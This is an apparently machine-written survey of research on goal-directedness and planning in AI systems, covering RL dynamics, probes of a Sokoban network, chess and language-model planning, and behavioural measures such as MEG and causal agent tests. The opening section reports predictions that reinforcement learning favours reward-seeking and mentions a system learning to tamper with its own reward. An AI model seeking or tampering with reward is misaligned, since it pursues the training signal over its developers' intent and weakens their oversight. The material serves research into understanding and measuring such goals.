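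Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explores the idea with a toy model. In each attempt at a task, a system either reasons about how to get reward or uses a skill specific to that environment. Whichever earns more reward becomes more frequent, but the skills also improve with practice and may come to earn as much as reasoning does.

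Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts and has an early advantage over specific skills. In the simplest version of such a model, the logarithm of its odds rises in proportion to that advantage. If the logarithm has risen by 3 when the specific skills catch up, reward-seeking ends up in about 17% of attempts. If practice in other environments makes reward-seeking spread three times as fast but does not help the specific skills, the logarithm rises by 9 before they catch up, and reward-seeking ends up in about 99% of attempts.

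This result holds only if reward-seeking has an advantage and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other. The prediction concerns general strategies, which need not involve inner search. One commenter points out that a system could learn step by step to tamper with its own reward without planning to, and that a far-sighted planner could treat its reward as fixed.

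### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers can also look for inner search directly. One of the best-studied networks plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, following a design by Arthur Guez and colleagues. Each level had four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The network had three layers and ran through them three times before each move. Nobody gave it a planning program or a model of the game's rules.

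#### Extra time to think

When the researchers made the network wait for six steps before its first move, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The benefit appeared early in training and was greatest in levels with long solutions. Extra time also helped when the obvious first move was a trap. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

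The network also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points and finishing a level adds 10, so a circle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points. Most circles came in the first five steps, and forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of those. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the network made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of cases.

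These results show that the network uses extra computation to choose better moves, but they would also fit a heuristic that takes several steps to calculate.

#### Reading and changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained probes, simple formulas that predict future events from the network's present activity. If a probe has found the network's plan, changing the activity it reads should change what the network does. The table gives the results on 1,000 levels. The prediction score is 100% for a perfect probe and penalises both false alarms and misses.

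| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Changes that worked, on average | Changes that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if the network followed any of the three alternative directions. This is reasonable because some directions would push a box into a dead end, and the network generally did not follow those. The plan thus consists mostly of routes for the boxes. The next-box probe shows why prediction alone is weak evidence, since it predicted well but changing the activity it read had little effect.

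In a nearly empty level, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for four steps. The network followed it, but once they stopped interfering, it switched to a route with fewer turns. In another level, the probe first showed a box going down and right, then showed the different route that the network used. The network can therefore revise a plan. But the team found no sign of several plans present at once, or of values that might be used to choose between them. They considered the evidence for a plan conclusive, but the evidence for search from the probes very slight.

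Good search should also work on unfamiliar problems. The network's final stage could handle only 10 × 10 grids, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout of the next move. The altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 180 of 482 that were no larger than the training levels. Its method therefore works on some problems beyond its training, though much less reliably than a conventional search program with enough time.

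#### How the network builds its routes

Later studies found some of the missing parts. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about finding goals inside game-playing agents, summarises them as showing that the network uses bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the target until the two searches meet. This can greatly reduce the number of routes to check. With three options at each step, a ten-step search from one end has 59,049 possible routes, while two five-step searches have 486 in total.

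In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced these steps to particular connections. For each square, the network has separate activity for each direction a box might move. Learned connections extend this activity to neighbouring squares, which lengthens the route from either end. The strength of the activity works like an estimate of value. When two branches conflict, the weaker one fades, and a branch that runs into an obstacle can fade back from that point.

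This is evidence that the network compares candidates, though these are pieces of routes rather than complete solutions. The network also handles each box largely separately, whereas a standard search program would consider the positions of all the boxes together. It is searching by Sourbut's definition, since it proposes options and weighs them. It is less clear whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the criteria it uses to value options are spread over many connections and no single part represents the objective.

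### Look-ahead in chess

Chess programs usually combine a neural network with a separate search program. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of one such program, Leela Chess Zero, without its search program. The network receives a position and proposes a move in a single pass. The researchers chose puzzles that a strong network solves but a weaker one does not, because easy puzzles might need only pattern recognition.

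The team copied activity from a slightly altered position into the network's processing of the original one. Replacing the activity on the square of a good future move often made the network worse at choosing its present move, while replacing it on most other squares had little effect. Some parts of the network also carried information between the squares of present and future moves. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

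This shows that the network uses information about later moves, but it could do so by following a single promising line. Diogo Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it takes account of alternative sequences in some positions. How far ahead it looks varies greatly from position to position. The evidence that it compares lines is therefore weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers have identified a mechanism for selecting one branch over another.

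Networks may also plan in less orderly settings. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks to explore, find food and survive in a simulated landscape. The networks remembered patches of food and showed what the researchers call implicit planning. This suggests that the networks' activity predicts their future behaviour, but not that they compare several possible routes.

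### Planning in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model, which produces text one piece at a time, plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the internal representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

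The researchers also inserted ending words of their own, and in a sample of 25 poems the model wrote a line that led to the inserted word about 70% of the time. The model had therefore chosen an ending and then written a line to reach it. It represented more than one candidate ending at once, but the experiment did not show how it chose between them, and the plan covered only one line.

Not every model plans ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied a stricter test to Gemma 2, a much smaller model with about 2 billion parameters. To count as planning, a future word had to be represented in the model in advance and influence the words leading up to it. Gemma improvised its rhymes, but when writing code it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar tasks.

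Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length in writing before answering. Given the Countdown puzzle with a target of 950, such a model may try one combination, calculate that the result is too low, and go back to try another. Its written reasoning then contains both the candidates and their evaluations. This text may not include everything that determines the answer, but it can clearly function as a search. The same model can therefore build a single plan in its internal activity and compare many plans in its text.

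### Changing the value of an outcome

Finding a plan does not show whether a system chose it for its outcome. Psychologists test this in rats with outcome devaluation, the lever-pressing experiment in which they pair the food with nausea.

The experimenter gives no food during the final test session, because a rat that tasted the food after pressing could learn that pressing now has a bad result. In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500 before making the food unpleasant. The rats with less training then pressed less, but those with more training pressed about as much as before. An action can therefore begin as a means to an outcome and become a habit with more training.

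Suppose a reinforcement learning agent has stored a value of 10 for pressing a lever that delivers food, and the food's true value then drops to −5. If the agent relies on the stored value, it will press at first. If each press without food reduces the stored value by a tenth of its current level, it will take seven presses to fall below 5. If the agent instead predicts that pressing leads to food and then looks up the food's value, it will get −5 before it presses.

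Verschure and colleagues also require the agent to know what its actions cause. To test this, experimenters can give a rat food just as often when it doesn't press a lever as when it does. If food arrives in 5% of seconds with a press and 5% of seconds without one, pressing makes no difference, and a rat that is pressing to get food should press less often. This change takes longer to appear because the rat has to learn the new arrangement.

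Even a goal-directed rat may not respond at once to a change in its needs. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that rats trained while hungry often kept pressing the lever after a full meal unless they had previously eaten that food when full. They apparently had to learn what the food was worth in their new state. If a rat keeps pressing, the food's new value has not affected its choice, which could be because the rat is acting out of habit or because it has not yet learned that value.

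Several of the earlier systems would fail this test. After the experimenters reversed the rewards, the prediction-and-noise networks needed up to 500,000 steps to prefer the new best action. The trained modular network would keep returning to full agreement even after agreement began to cause conflict. An active inference agent would do better because it uses its preferences to compare plans, so a change in a preference could change its next action.

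### Changing a network's target

One way to test a neural network for internal search is to change its goal and see whether all its behaviour shifts to serve the new one. Wentworth calls a search process "retargetable" if it will plan for whatever goal it is given. In a network with such a process, an engineer might be able to find the part that holds the goal and put a different goal there.

Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze and found eleven channels of activity that tracked the cheese's position. By changing these channels, they could often draw the agent to another part of the maze, but their control was incomplete. The agent also tended to go to the top right, where the cheese had been during training.

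*Searching for Goals* reports a harder test in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. Its author trained probes on the agent's internal activity to predict which of several likely goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes given only the information on the game screen. The situation usually made the next sensible goal obvious. Pushing the agent's activity in the directions found by the probes did not make the agent pursue other goals.

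A second method worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further, each with a new reward, such as one for killing cows, and then replaced connections in the original agent with the matching ones that had changed most in a copy. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million connections was enough for the original to earn about as much of the new reward as the copy did.

*Searching for Goals* suggests that the new connections may only have strengthened existing reflexes, such as approaching a cow when one is near, rather than changed the agent's goal. Different rewards also changed different sets of connections, so there was no single set where an arbitrary goal could be specified. The paper concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals but no long-range reasoning that someone could redirect.

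The Sokoban network, by contrast, plans well and adjusts when a new level moves the targets, but its goal is always to put boxes on targets. The game has no other goal, so the kind of retargeting tried in Craftax is not feasible. Language models are easier to redirect because a user can state a new goal in words, and the model will often start planning for it immediately. They are this flexible because they were trained on descriptions of a very wide range of goals.

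### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues separate reactive behaviour from two more advanced kinds. A reactive system responds only to its present state, as a thermostat does. A system with "sentient" behaviour chooses what to do by modelling the consequences of its actions. Intentional behaviour also requires a particular end state that the system is trying to reach.

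"Sentient" is again a technical term here that does not imply feelings, and it is easy to misunderstand in the same way as before. Kagan, who led the DishBrain experiment, is one of the paper's authors. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, described the cultures as ones that "spontaneously learn to play Pong", but the team softened this in the journal version, writing only that the cultures modulated their activity to improve their play.

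Friston and colleagues simulated the Pong experiments with agents that minimise free energy. The simulations show that minimising free energy can produce this kind of play, but they cannot show that the living neurons did the same. The argument from noise relies on units that only correct their own errors, so it would at most explain reactive behaviour.

For intentional behaviour, the agent works backwards from its endpoint. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 possible arrangements. Two of them are one move from the finished tower, two more are two moves away, and the furthest eight are seven moves away. Once the agent has worked out these distances, it only has to choose a move that brings it one step closer. An agent that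 looked only two moves ahead could not tell most of its options apart when it was far from the finished tower.

This method would pass a test of retargeting, even though it does not compare complete plans. If someone moved the endpoint to a different peg, the agent could recalculate the distances and change its next move without further training. Comparing candidates and pursuing a replaceable endpoint are therefore separate abilities. Friston and colleagues classify behaviour directed at an endpoint as intentional, even if someone else supplied the endpoint.

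## Judging goal-directedness from behaviour

Researchers found the Sokoban network's plans by examining its internal activity. Other accounts of goal-directedness rely mainly on behaviour. On some accounts, a system has a goal if it acts in a certain way, for instance by correcting its errors. On others, it has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps an observer predict what it will do.

Five cases help to compare these accounts:

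1. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.
2. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature.
3. The self-rewiring thermostat does the same, but redraws its connection at random when the temperature goes out of bounds.
4. A Hopfield network flips its units until it settles.
5. A planning program solves the Tower of Hanoi by working backwards from the finished tower.

Many people would say that the planner has a goal, but few would say that the marble does. Anyone who treats the two alike has to explain why this common view is wrong.

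### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose in a way that scientists could apply to both animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted the paths of enemy aircraft. If a plane flies at 100 metres per second and a shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, the gunner has to aim two kilometres ahead of it.

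*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defines input as any outside event that changes an object, and output as any change that the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is purposeful if it leads towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as when a homing torpedo meets a ship. The torpedo reaches the ship by negative feedback, detecting how far off course it is and steering to reduce the error. Some feedback also involves prediction. For example, a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

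Both thermostats meet this definition, and so does a planner that checks its progress. The marble is hard to exclude, because in thick syrup its distance from the bottom might halve every second, just as the thermostat's deviation halved at every step. Someone who saw only the two columns of numbers could not tell which came from the marble.

The difference is in how the correction happens. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, which looks back on the origins of cybernetics, explains that information went round the circuit and that energy was irrelevant. In a thermostat, a weak signal from the sensor switches a powerful heater. An engineer can cut or reverse the wire between them without damaging either. The marble has no such wire, because gravity and the slope push it directly. Both thermostats therefore differ from the marble in having a separate signal,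 but an observer can find it only by opening the system or interfering with it.

Settling networks can fall on either side of this distinction. In a simulated Hopfield network, each unit's satisfaction serves as its error signal. In the mass-and-spring version, forces move the masses directly, and the system is like a marble in a many-dimensional bowl.

In 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition is too broad, because things without a purpose, such as a stone falling to the ground, also come into definite relations with other things. He also argued that people can pursue things that do not exist, as when someone searches a dark room for matches that are not there. No signal can come from the missing matches, yet the purpose of the search is clear, at least to the person searching, who does not have to watch her own behaviour to know it.

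In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener argued that scientists must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself. One way to handle the case of a woman searching for matches is to say that she compares each object she touches with a stored idea of matches and continues while the two differ, so the error signal comes from inside her. This keeps the link between purpose and feedback, but it relies on an internal representation, which the definition of purpose was meant to avoid.

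### Persistence and plasticity

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel judged purpose by a broader pattern of behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if changes in the system compensate for disturbances and keep it heading towards that outcome. A dog that fails to jump a fence and then digs under it shows both.

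A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. To exclude such cases, Sommerhoff and Nagel added the requirement that the disturbance and the response be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow either without the other. A room can be cold while the heater is off, and only the thermostat's wiring links the two. But a force always pulls a marble on the side of the bowl towards the bottom.

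This requirement matches common sense about the marble, but the result depends on which variables the observer chooses. The force on the marble also depends on the shape of the bowl, which a potter could have made flat. Once a thermostat is wired, its heater follows the temperature as strictly as the force on the marble follows the slope. The settling network easily meets the requirement because its units can start in any combination of states, yet it seems no more purposeful than the marble.

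Persistence and plasticity can also pick out the wrong outcome as the goal. Animals reach death from every starting point and by many routes, but death is not their goal. A defender of these criteria can reply that a heater compensates for an open window by producing more heat, whereas nothing in an animal compensates for events that postpone its death.

The self-rewiring thermostat is more persistent than the ordinary one. Both recover when someone opens a window, but only the self-rewiring one recovers when a plumber swaps the heating and cooling pipes.

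### Wide basins and small targets

In 2020, the AI researcher Alex Flint gave a more general definition. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger basin of starting configurations, and it keeps doing so when it is disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, for example both the thermostat and the room, and no part of it has to contain a goal.

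All five cases can meet this definition. The marble meets it because friction turns its motion into heat; without friction it would roll back and forth forever. An obvious way to rank the cases is by how far each narrows down the possibilities. The table ranks them this way, using plausible numbers for the marble and thermostat, and the trained modular network as the example of settling.

| System | Starting configurations | Target configurations | Ratio |
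|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Anywhere in a bowl with a radius of 10 cm | Within 1 mm of the bottom | 10,000 |
| Thermostat | 0 °C to 40 °C | 19 °C to 21 °C | 20 |
| Trained network | 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states | 2 | About 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Planner | 27 arrangements of three discs | 1 | 27 |

The planner scores far below the marble, so this ratio is not a good measure of purpose. The kinds of disturbance a system can survive are more informative. The self-rewiring thermostat has the same ratio as the ordinary one, but its basin also includes rooms with swapped pipes.

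In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that Flint's definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint suggested looking for systems that someone can redirect towards a new target, but changing almost any part of a system changes where it tends to end up. For instance, moving the lowest point of the bowl redirects the marble but doesn't make the bowl an agent.

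### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether a system has goals by how useful it is to attribute goals to it when predicting its behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them.

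*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses examples from Dennett to compare explaining a system by its mechanism with explaining it by its goals. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a particular curve, but a desire to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanism, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple to describe as the goal, "keep the room close to the set temperature". One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A list of its weights would be long and hard to interpret, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description.

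The self-rewiring thermostat stops being a borderline case of goal-directedness when someone swaps the pipes, because a fixed rule for switching the heater no longer describes its behaviour, but the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature still does. However, the goal is a poor predictor while the thermostat is trying new connections, because it may heat a room that is already too hot.

Samengo describes attributing a purpose as a trade-off between the simplicity of a description and the errors it causes. In Maxwell's thought experiment, "the gas wants to shrink" predicts the gas's behaviour well while the demon is guarding the door, but fails when the demon is away.

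*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) takes the intentional stance to mean roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett himself was less sceptical, and thought that the patterns that make the stance's predictions work are real, even if an observer has to take the stance to notice them.

#### Agents and devices

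Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to choose between stances. They start with equal odds for "agent" and "device", then update the odds according to how well each description predicts the system's actions.

In the test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it, but sometimes makes mistakes. The odds in the table are calculated from the scores reported for this test.

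| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because its balloon is harder to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there.

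The result also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, "device" was the better description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, "agent" was better by a huge margin.

#### A goal for every system

An observer who allows every possible goal will always find one that fits. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves this for a framework in which the goal is to make some event happen at least once. The fit may be trivial. For example, if the event happens whatever the system does, all behaviour achieves the goal equally well.

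McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system's behaviour is deterministic if and only if it is the single best way to pursue some goal in some environment. A marble's motion is deterministic, so it is also the best way to pursue some goal. Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour, even one for which the behaviour is uniquely best, therefore does not distinguish goal-directed systems from others. McGregor and colleagues accept this, and question whether observers can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

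In this framework, an observer can attribute odd beliefs to an agent. Suppose a blindfolded darts player wants to hit the board at least once. She should throw each dart as if all the earlier ones had missed, because if one has already hit, this throw makes no difference. Her behaviour therefore fits the belief that she has missed every time, and an observer can attribute that belief to her even if she has probably succeeded and doesn't hold it.

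### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random.

For each level of success a system could have, from complete incompetence to perfection, the method constructs the most random (highest-entropy) behaviour that achieves that level. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and how well it achieves it. The method then finds which of these behaviours best predicts what the real system does, and compares those predictions with random guessing.

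Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes to the cheese with probability p, and the observer predicts that it will do so with probability q. The average score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) − ln ½

The first two terms measure how well the observer predicts the mouse, and the last subtracts the result for a random guess. The best prediction is q = p. For a mouse that takes the cheese 90% of the time, this gives

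0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln ½ = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The scores from separate choices add up, and the total measures the strength of the evidence. Twenty choices by the 90% mouse typically give about 7.4 nats, or odds of about 1,600 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice.

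A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score as one that takes it 90% of the time, because the two behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system that does worse than chance could instead get a negative score.

The score is zero if the system cannot affect the outcome, and it tends to be lower for easy goals. In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal. Perfect behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. When the researchers extended the goal to three or four squares, the score fell to between 17 and 19, because more ways of behaving would succeed. The score stayed above 32 when the method was used to select the goal as well, since the agent always headed for the nearest squares and a narrower goal described that behaviour well.

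#### What counts as a choice

An ordinary thermostat that always heats a cold room and cools a hot one scores 0.69 nats per choice, the same as the perfect mouse. So does the marble, if the observer treats rolling left or right as a choice and the bottom of the bowl as the goal. A thermostat with crossed pipes, which makes every deviation worse, also scores 0.69 unless the method gives negative scores for doing worse than chance. Any distinction between the marble and the rest comes from the observer's earlier decision about which movements count as choices, not from the measure.

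The choice of outcome matters just as much. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome. An observer would therefore learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. An observer who overlooks the outcome a system pursues may also get a score that is much too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness, and a system with a low score may still have a goal.

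### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues describe agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is good at stopping water, but it isn't an agent by this account because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They use this example to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does.

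"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time, this chance falls to 0.30, and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will then choose left.

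A further test can show whether the mouse values its position for its own sake or only as a means to the cheese. If it is only a means, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

The table applies the causal test to the five cases. Kenton and colleagues discuss only the ordinary thermostat.

| System | Change in the effects of its behaviour | Whether it adapts |
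|---|---|---|
| Marble | Someone turns the bowl over, so that rolling downhill leads away from the centre | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | A plumber swaps the pipes | No |
| Self-rewiring thermostat | A plumber swaps the pipes | Yes, after one or more random redraws |
| Trained modular network | Someone reverses the original connections between modules, so that agreement causes conflict | No, it keeps returning to agreement |
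| Planner | A programmer changes what its moves do | Yes, once its model includes the change |

The causal test counts the planner as an agent, but not the marble or an ordinary thermostat. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater had worked the other way round. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since the training process adapts but the finished system generally does not. A language model with fixed connections may be an exception if text it reads while working leads it to change its behaviour.

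#### Adapting by later rewiring

The self-rewiring thermostat adapts only after it has failed. Kenton and colleagues let a mouse learn about a change through repeated trials, and they judge its behaviour after it has learned. The thermostat meets this standard because swapping the pipes reverses the connection it ends up with. It also meets their condition that this response should vanish if the system's actions have no effect, since swapping the pipes makes no difference to the thermostat when the heater is disconnected.

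The engineered bacterium should also pass the test. If a biologist swapped the useful enzymes between its two sets of genes, starved cells should end up in the opposite state from before, because no sensor links a particular state to a particular shortage.

A system can pass in this way without foresight. The planner can change its next move as soon as its model changes, while the thermostat responds only after the temperature has moved away from its set point. Outcome devaluation is stricter in this respect because the rat has no chance to learn from a bad result. The proofs of Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents choose the best available behaviour, whereas an ultrastable system keeps the first wiring that works. A homeostat with several workable wirings might end up in a different one by chance, which could look like adaptation.

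#### Choosing what to change

The causal test can reveal goals that are easy to miss. Suppose a system recommends articles to maximize predicted clicks, using a model of each reader's original opinions. If engineers built that model from past clicks, a change in how articles influence readers would change the model, and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can be influencing readers in a goal-directed way, even though it bases its predictions on their original opinions.

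MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires distinguishing ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. The method doesn't define which is which, so the same mouse can count as an agent in one diagram but not in another that describes the same facts. Their own score avoids this problem but covers only the situations that the system actually encounters. They suggest that measuring the score after the kinds of changes Kenton and colleagues use might help separate real goals from accidental ones.

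### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no behavioural measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score reflects only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it. They support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

In one variation, the cheese is missing, so all strategies are equally good, and a mouse that searches hard is no closer to the best strategy than one that wanders. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. However, the MEG formula gives every mouse in this maze the minimum score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that all the mice are then still equally goal-directed.

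This is Taylor's problem of the missing matches again, and the best reply is to treat the score as evidence. Watching a mouse in a maze without cheese cannot show whether it wants cheese, but a researcher could find out by putting the cheese back. The causal test already accounts for this, because its result depends on what the mouse would do in other circumstances.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes, so random movement is again as good as any other. If every choice leads to the same value, the formula gives zero however the observer draws the diagram, although Rajcic and Søgaard say the verdict depends on how the observer sets up the model. Zero seems to be the right answer, because an outcome that would happen anyway is no evidence that the mouse was trying to bring it about.

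A maze with two mice is harder to analyse. If each mouse's best move depends on the other's, an observer has to model what each expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to do. A measure that nobody can calculate has little practical use, but this does not make it subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

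They also doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its connections. The program did no better than chance. Different connections can do the same job, so a goal may have no single internal signature. However, this is a hard test because it uses raw connection strengths. The successful probes of the Sokoban network used its activity during play and compared different moments within one network. Xu and Rivera's measure also uses activity, to distinguish networks trained with rare rewards from those trained with frequent ones.

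Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest point is that the observer has to supply the candidate goals. But a measurement can be objective even if it depends on a chosen standard. A train's speed depends on whether an observer measures it relative to the ground or to another train, but there is only one right answer once the observer has chosen. The mouse's score is equally definite once an observer has specified the choices, the outcome and the environment, though it can't be used to determine which specification describes the mouse's own goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals directly.

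### Ability, willingness and belief

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to tell these apart in language models. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method measures the relevant abilities separately, then calculates how well the model would do if it used them fully and compares this with how well it actually does.

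Suppose a task has three steps, and a model completes each step 90% of the time when tested on it alone. If the model used these abilities fully, it should complete the whole task about 73% of the time (0.9³). If it completes the task only 40% of the time, the measured abilities do not explain the shortfall. The model may not be using those abilities fully, or it may lack another ability, such as keeping track of several steps at once.

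Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. The method can also handle a stone that cannot move towards cheese, because doing nothing is the best it can do. But the method is informative only for systems that can use less than their full ability. An ordinary thermostat always uses its full ability, so it would get a perfect score.

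False beliefs can also make a goal-directed system fail. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with about 20 billion parameters that moved one square at a time through grids with walls. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

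The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. It always fetched the key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked the way. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activity. The probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal only roughly, and often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Many failures could therefore come from a poor internal map rather than weak goal-directedness.

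This figure should be compared with chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so an arbitrary move has a fair chance of fitting any particular map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall (about 87%) than the reconstructed maps (about 83%). Changing the model's activity at single layers did not change its moves, so the experiment does not establish that the model was using the map the probe found.

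*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another measure, the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part scores how firmly an AI system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A purely reactive system with no representation of a goal is at level 0. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context is at level 2.

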